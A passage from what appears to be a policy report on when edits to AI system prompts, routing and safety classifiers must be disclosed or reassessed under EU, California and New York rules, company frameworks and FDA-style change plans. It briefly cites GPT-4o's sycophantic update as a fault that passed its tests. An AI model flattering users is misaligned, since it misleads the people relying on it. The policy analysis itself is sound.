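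A developer that signs the code must explain in a Model Report why the risks of its model are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reason to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined", for example because the model's capabilities, tendencies or available tools "have changed or will change materially", or because the way AI systems use the model has materially changed. If the developer causes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before release. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as a model whose behaviour and tools haven't changed.

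Although the code focuses on models, it also covers other parts of the system. The Model Report must include the system prompt and describe all the safety measures, and the glossary counts a version with different safeguards as a different version of the model. Loosening a classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons could undermine the justification, and the developer would have to reassess the risk before releasing the change. A developer who needed to tighten the same classifier in an emergency could normally release the change at once. The code doesn't mention routing, but sending requests to a configuration with more computing power or new tools could count as a material change.

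Anthropic's 25-word limit would almost certainly not have required an update to the report, because shorter coding answers don't affect catastrophic risk. Even if it had, the public would have seen little of it, because the full report goes to the EU's AI Office. The developer publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce these risks, and may remove sensitive parts.

The AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 3 defines it as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Because the definition concerns the whole system, a new prompt that made applicant-ranking software favour certain universities could qualify, and the provider would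 then need a new assessment. However, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and they probably would not cover an ordinary AI shop assistant.

Abraham and Bucknall add that the Commission's guidance on modifying general-purpose models relies on a computing-power threshold. That is workable for fine-tuning, but a prompt edit uses no training compute.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines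 this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

*California SB 53* (2025, AGORA copy) requires large developers to publish how they decide when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", but it doesn't define "substantially modified". A developer could include changes to prompts, routes and classifiers in its definition, but the law doesn't require this. The law's definition of a frontier model counts fine-tuning and other modifications towards training compute, so the drafters were probably thinking mainly of changes to weights.

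The law can also apply to a classifier because a large developer must comply with its published safety framework. If the developer promises in its framework to filter weapons requests, quietly removing the filter would breach that duty. This applies only to promises that the developer has chosen to make in enough detail.

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same words. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act did not require a transparency report and that an amendment copied the requirement from California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, but the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The text from the New York State Senate also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it after any "material change", but the statement lists only owners, addresses and contact details,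 so a new system prompt would not affect it.

New York may still end up with a clearer trigger. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the act creates an office that can make rules. That office could try to specify which changes count as substantial.

| Rule | Trigger words | Status in December 2026 | Prompts, routes and classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
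| EU Code of Practice | "materially undermined" | Applies to signatories | Covered if the change undermines the case that risks are acceptable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "substantial modification" | Postponed | Covered if unplanned and the change affects compliance or purpose |
| California SB 53 | "substantially modified version" | In force | Left to each developer's definition |
| New York RAISE Act | "substantially modified version" | Starts 1 January 2027 | Left to each developer's definition, unless new rules intervene |

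A separate California law on training data has a broader trigger, a "substantial modification" of a generative AI "system or service", according to the summary on CalMatters' bill tracker. But the law requires developers to document their training data, which a prompt edit doesn't change, so the broader wording does little to get prompt edits disclosed.

### Company triggers

AI developers also set their own rules for when to retest models. Before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a new model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed, which it tied to a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Engineers could apply these thresholds with little dispute, but the thresholds were meant to catch dangerous new abilities, and changes to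 prompts or routing would rarely reach them. The 2026 version relies on Risk Reports and safety roadmaps.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a wider trigger. Besides new frontier models, it covered a "significant change in the deployment conditions" of an existing model that made the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable. One example was allowing customers to fine-tune the model. A major change to a classifier could plausibly count too, since the safety case for a dangerous model may depend on it. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 wording may not describe its current duties.

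Neither company designed its trigger for everyday faults like those in the GPT-4o update and Claude Code. The legal rules on frontier models have the same gap because they focus on catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is a reasonable place for a law to start, but disclosure of most harm to ordinary customers is still voluntary.

### Approving future changes in advance

Medical regulators can avoid deciding after each update whether it was substantial by authorising planned changes in advance. In the United States, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan describes the specific changes the maker expects to make, how it will test and release each one, and their benefits and risks. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled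 devices in December 2024.

The maker of a hypothetical program that looks for tumours in lung scans might get permission for a plan to retrain it on images from new scanner models. The plan would fix the test set, require the retrained program to find at least as many tumours as before, and limit the number of false alarms. Extending the program to heart disease would change its purpose and fall outside the plan.

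The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Both approaches let the provider improve its product within limits the regulator has seen beforehand.

A plan of this kind could work for a single component of an AI product. For the hypothetical chatbot's classifier, it might look like this:

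```
permitted change    threshold between 0.75 and 0.85
test set            2,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless prompts, kept secret
must hold           recall at least 94%; false positives at most 0.1%
release             10% of users for 7 days, then everyone
public record       date and direction of the change, within 5 days
outside the plan    new model, new subject area, or any failed test
```

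The proposed higher threshold would fail because it lowers recall to 90%. The engineers would then have to make their case to whoever authorised the plan.

Such a plan is much harder to write for a general-purpose model. The lung program has one purpose, and doctors can check its answers against later diagnoses. People use a chatbot for tax forms, relationship advice and computer code, often in ways the developer didn't foresee, and there may be no agreed right answer. GPT-4o's sycophantic update passed the tests OpenAI had chosen, so a plan built on those tests would have allowed it in advance. Chatbots also change faster than medical devices, so a safe range written for today's model might make no sense for the next one.

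For such a plan to work for a general-purpose model, regulators would need tests that reliably predict the harms they care about and someone with the expertise to set the limits. They would also need a way to confirm that the deployed version is the one that passed, which none of the nine providers offers. Until then, plans for particular uses or components seem more realistic. A hospital could have a plan covering its assistant's prompts and a fixed model snapshot, even if the model's developer could not write one for every use.

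### Reasons against disclosing everything

The strongest objection to disclosure is that it can help attackers. Publishing a classifier's exact threshold carries this risk, and describing a newly blocked attack may teach it to people who can use it elsewhere. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow developers to redact information to protect security or trade secrets. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

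Requiring notice before every release would also delay urgent repairs, such as the retailer's rule against address theft. Logging the change a few days after release would do little harm, and the component trigger's fixed reporting window allows it.

If a provider changes prompts, routes or classifiers ten times a week and sends a notice for each change, a company that uses five such providers would receive 2,600 notices a year. Reading them at ten minutes each would take more than 430 hours, and most would be about changes that never affected the company. People who receive that many notices soon stop reading them and miss any that matter. Experiments complicate notification further, since two customers may have different versions on the same day.

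Providers also have commercial reasons to say little about updates. Abraham and Bucknall expect them to resist fixed triggers because of the cost, exposure to audits and loss of flexibility. Competitors could also learn from a detailed changelog. Some of these concerns deserve sympathy, but providers have an obvious interest in describing commercial secrets as security matters. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5, for instance, protected a commercial interest, but users needed to know about them.

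Several measures would partly reduce the conflict. Dated snapshots help, but less than they appear to, because a provider can change a filter or the precision of the weights without renaming the snapshot. Published system prompts, such as those from Anthropic and xAI, help chatbot users interpret changes in behaviour, but they are less useful to the retailer, which writes its own prompt.

For classifiers, a provider could publish the date, subject and direction of a change without revealing the threshold. A notice such as "On 3 December we made the filter for medical questions stricter" would explain a sudden rise in refusals and give an attacker almost no useful information. A provider could also publish a fingerprint of each secret prompt or rule immediately and the text a year later. Outsiders could then check that the text matches the fingerprint, though they would still have to trust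 that the provider had used that text.

A public, machine-readable log would let software handle much of the volume. The retailer's software could ignore changes to image generation and open a ticket for any change that affects the snapshot the retailer uses. Only two of the nine providers had a machine-readable changelog. Providers could give more sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, as is already the arrangement for Model Reports under the EU code, and independent evaluators could examine a sample.

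Outsiders also need permission to check what providers disclose. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or plausibly could. Cohere explicitly bans it, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI prohibit building competing products, and those clauses might also cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall count both kinds of terms as restrictions, which is a strict reading. They propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, publish their methods and notify the provider. The EU code already contains a narrower protection. Its signatories promise not to retaliate against the independent evaluators they admit, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters like users' data and public safety.
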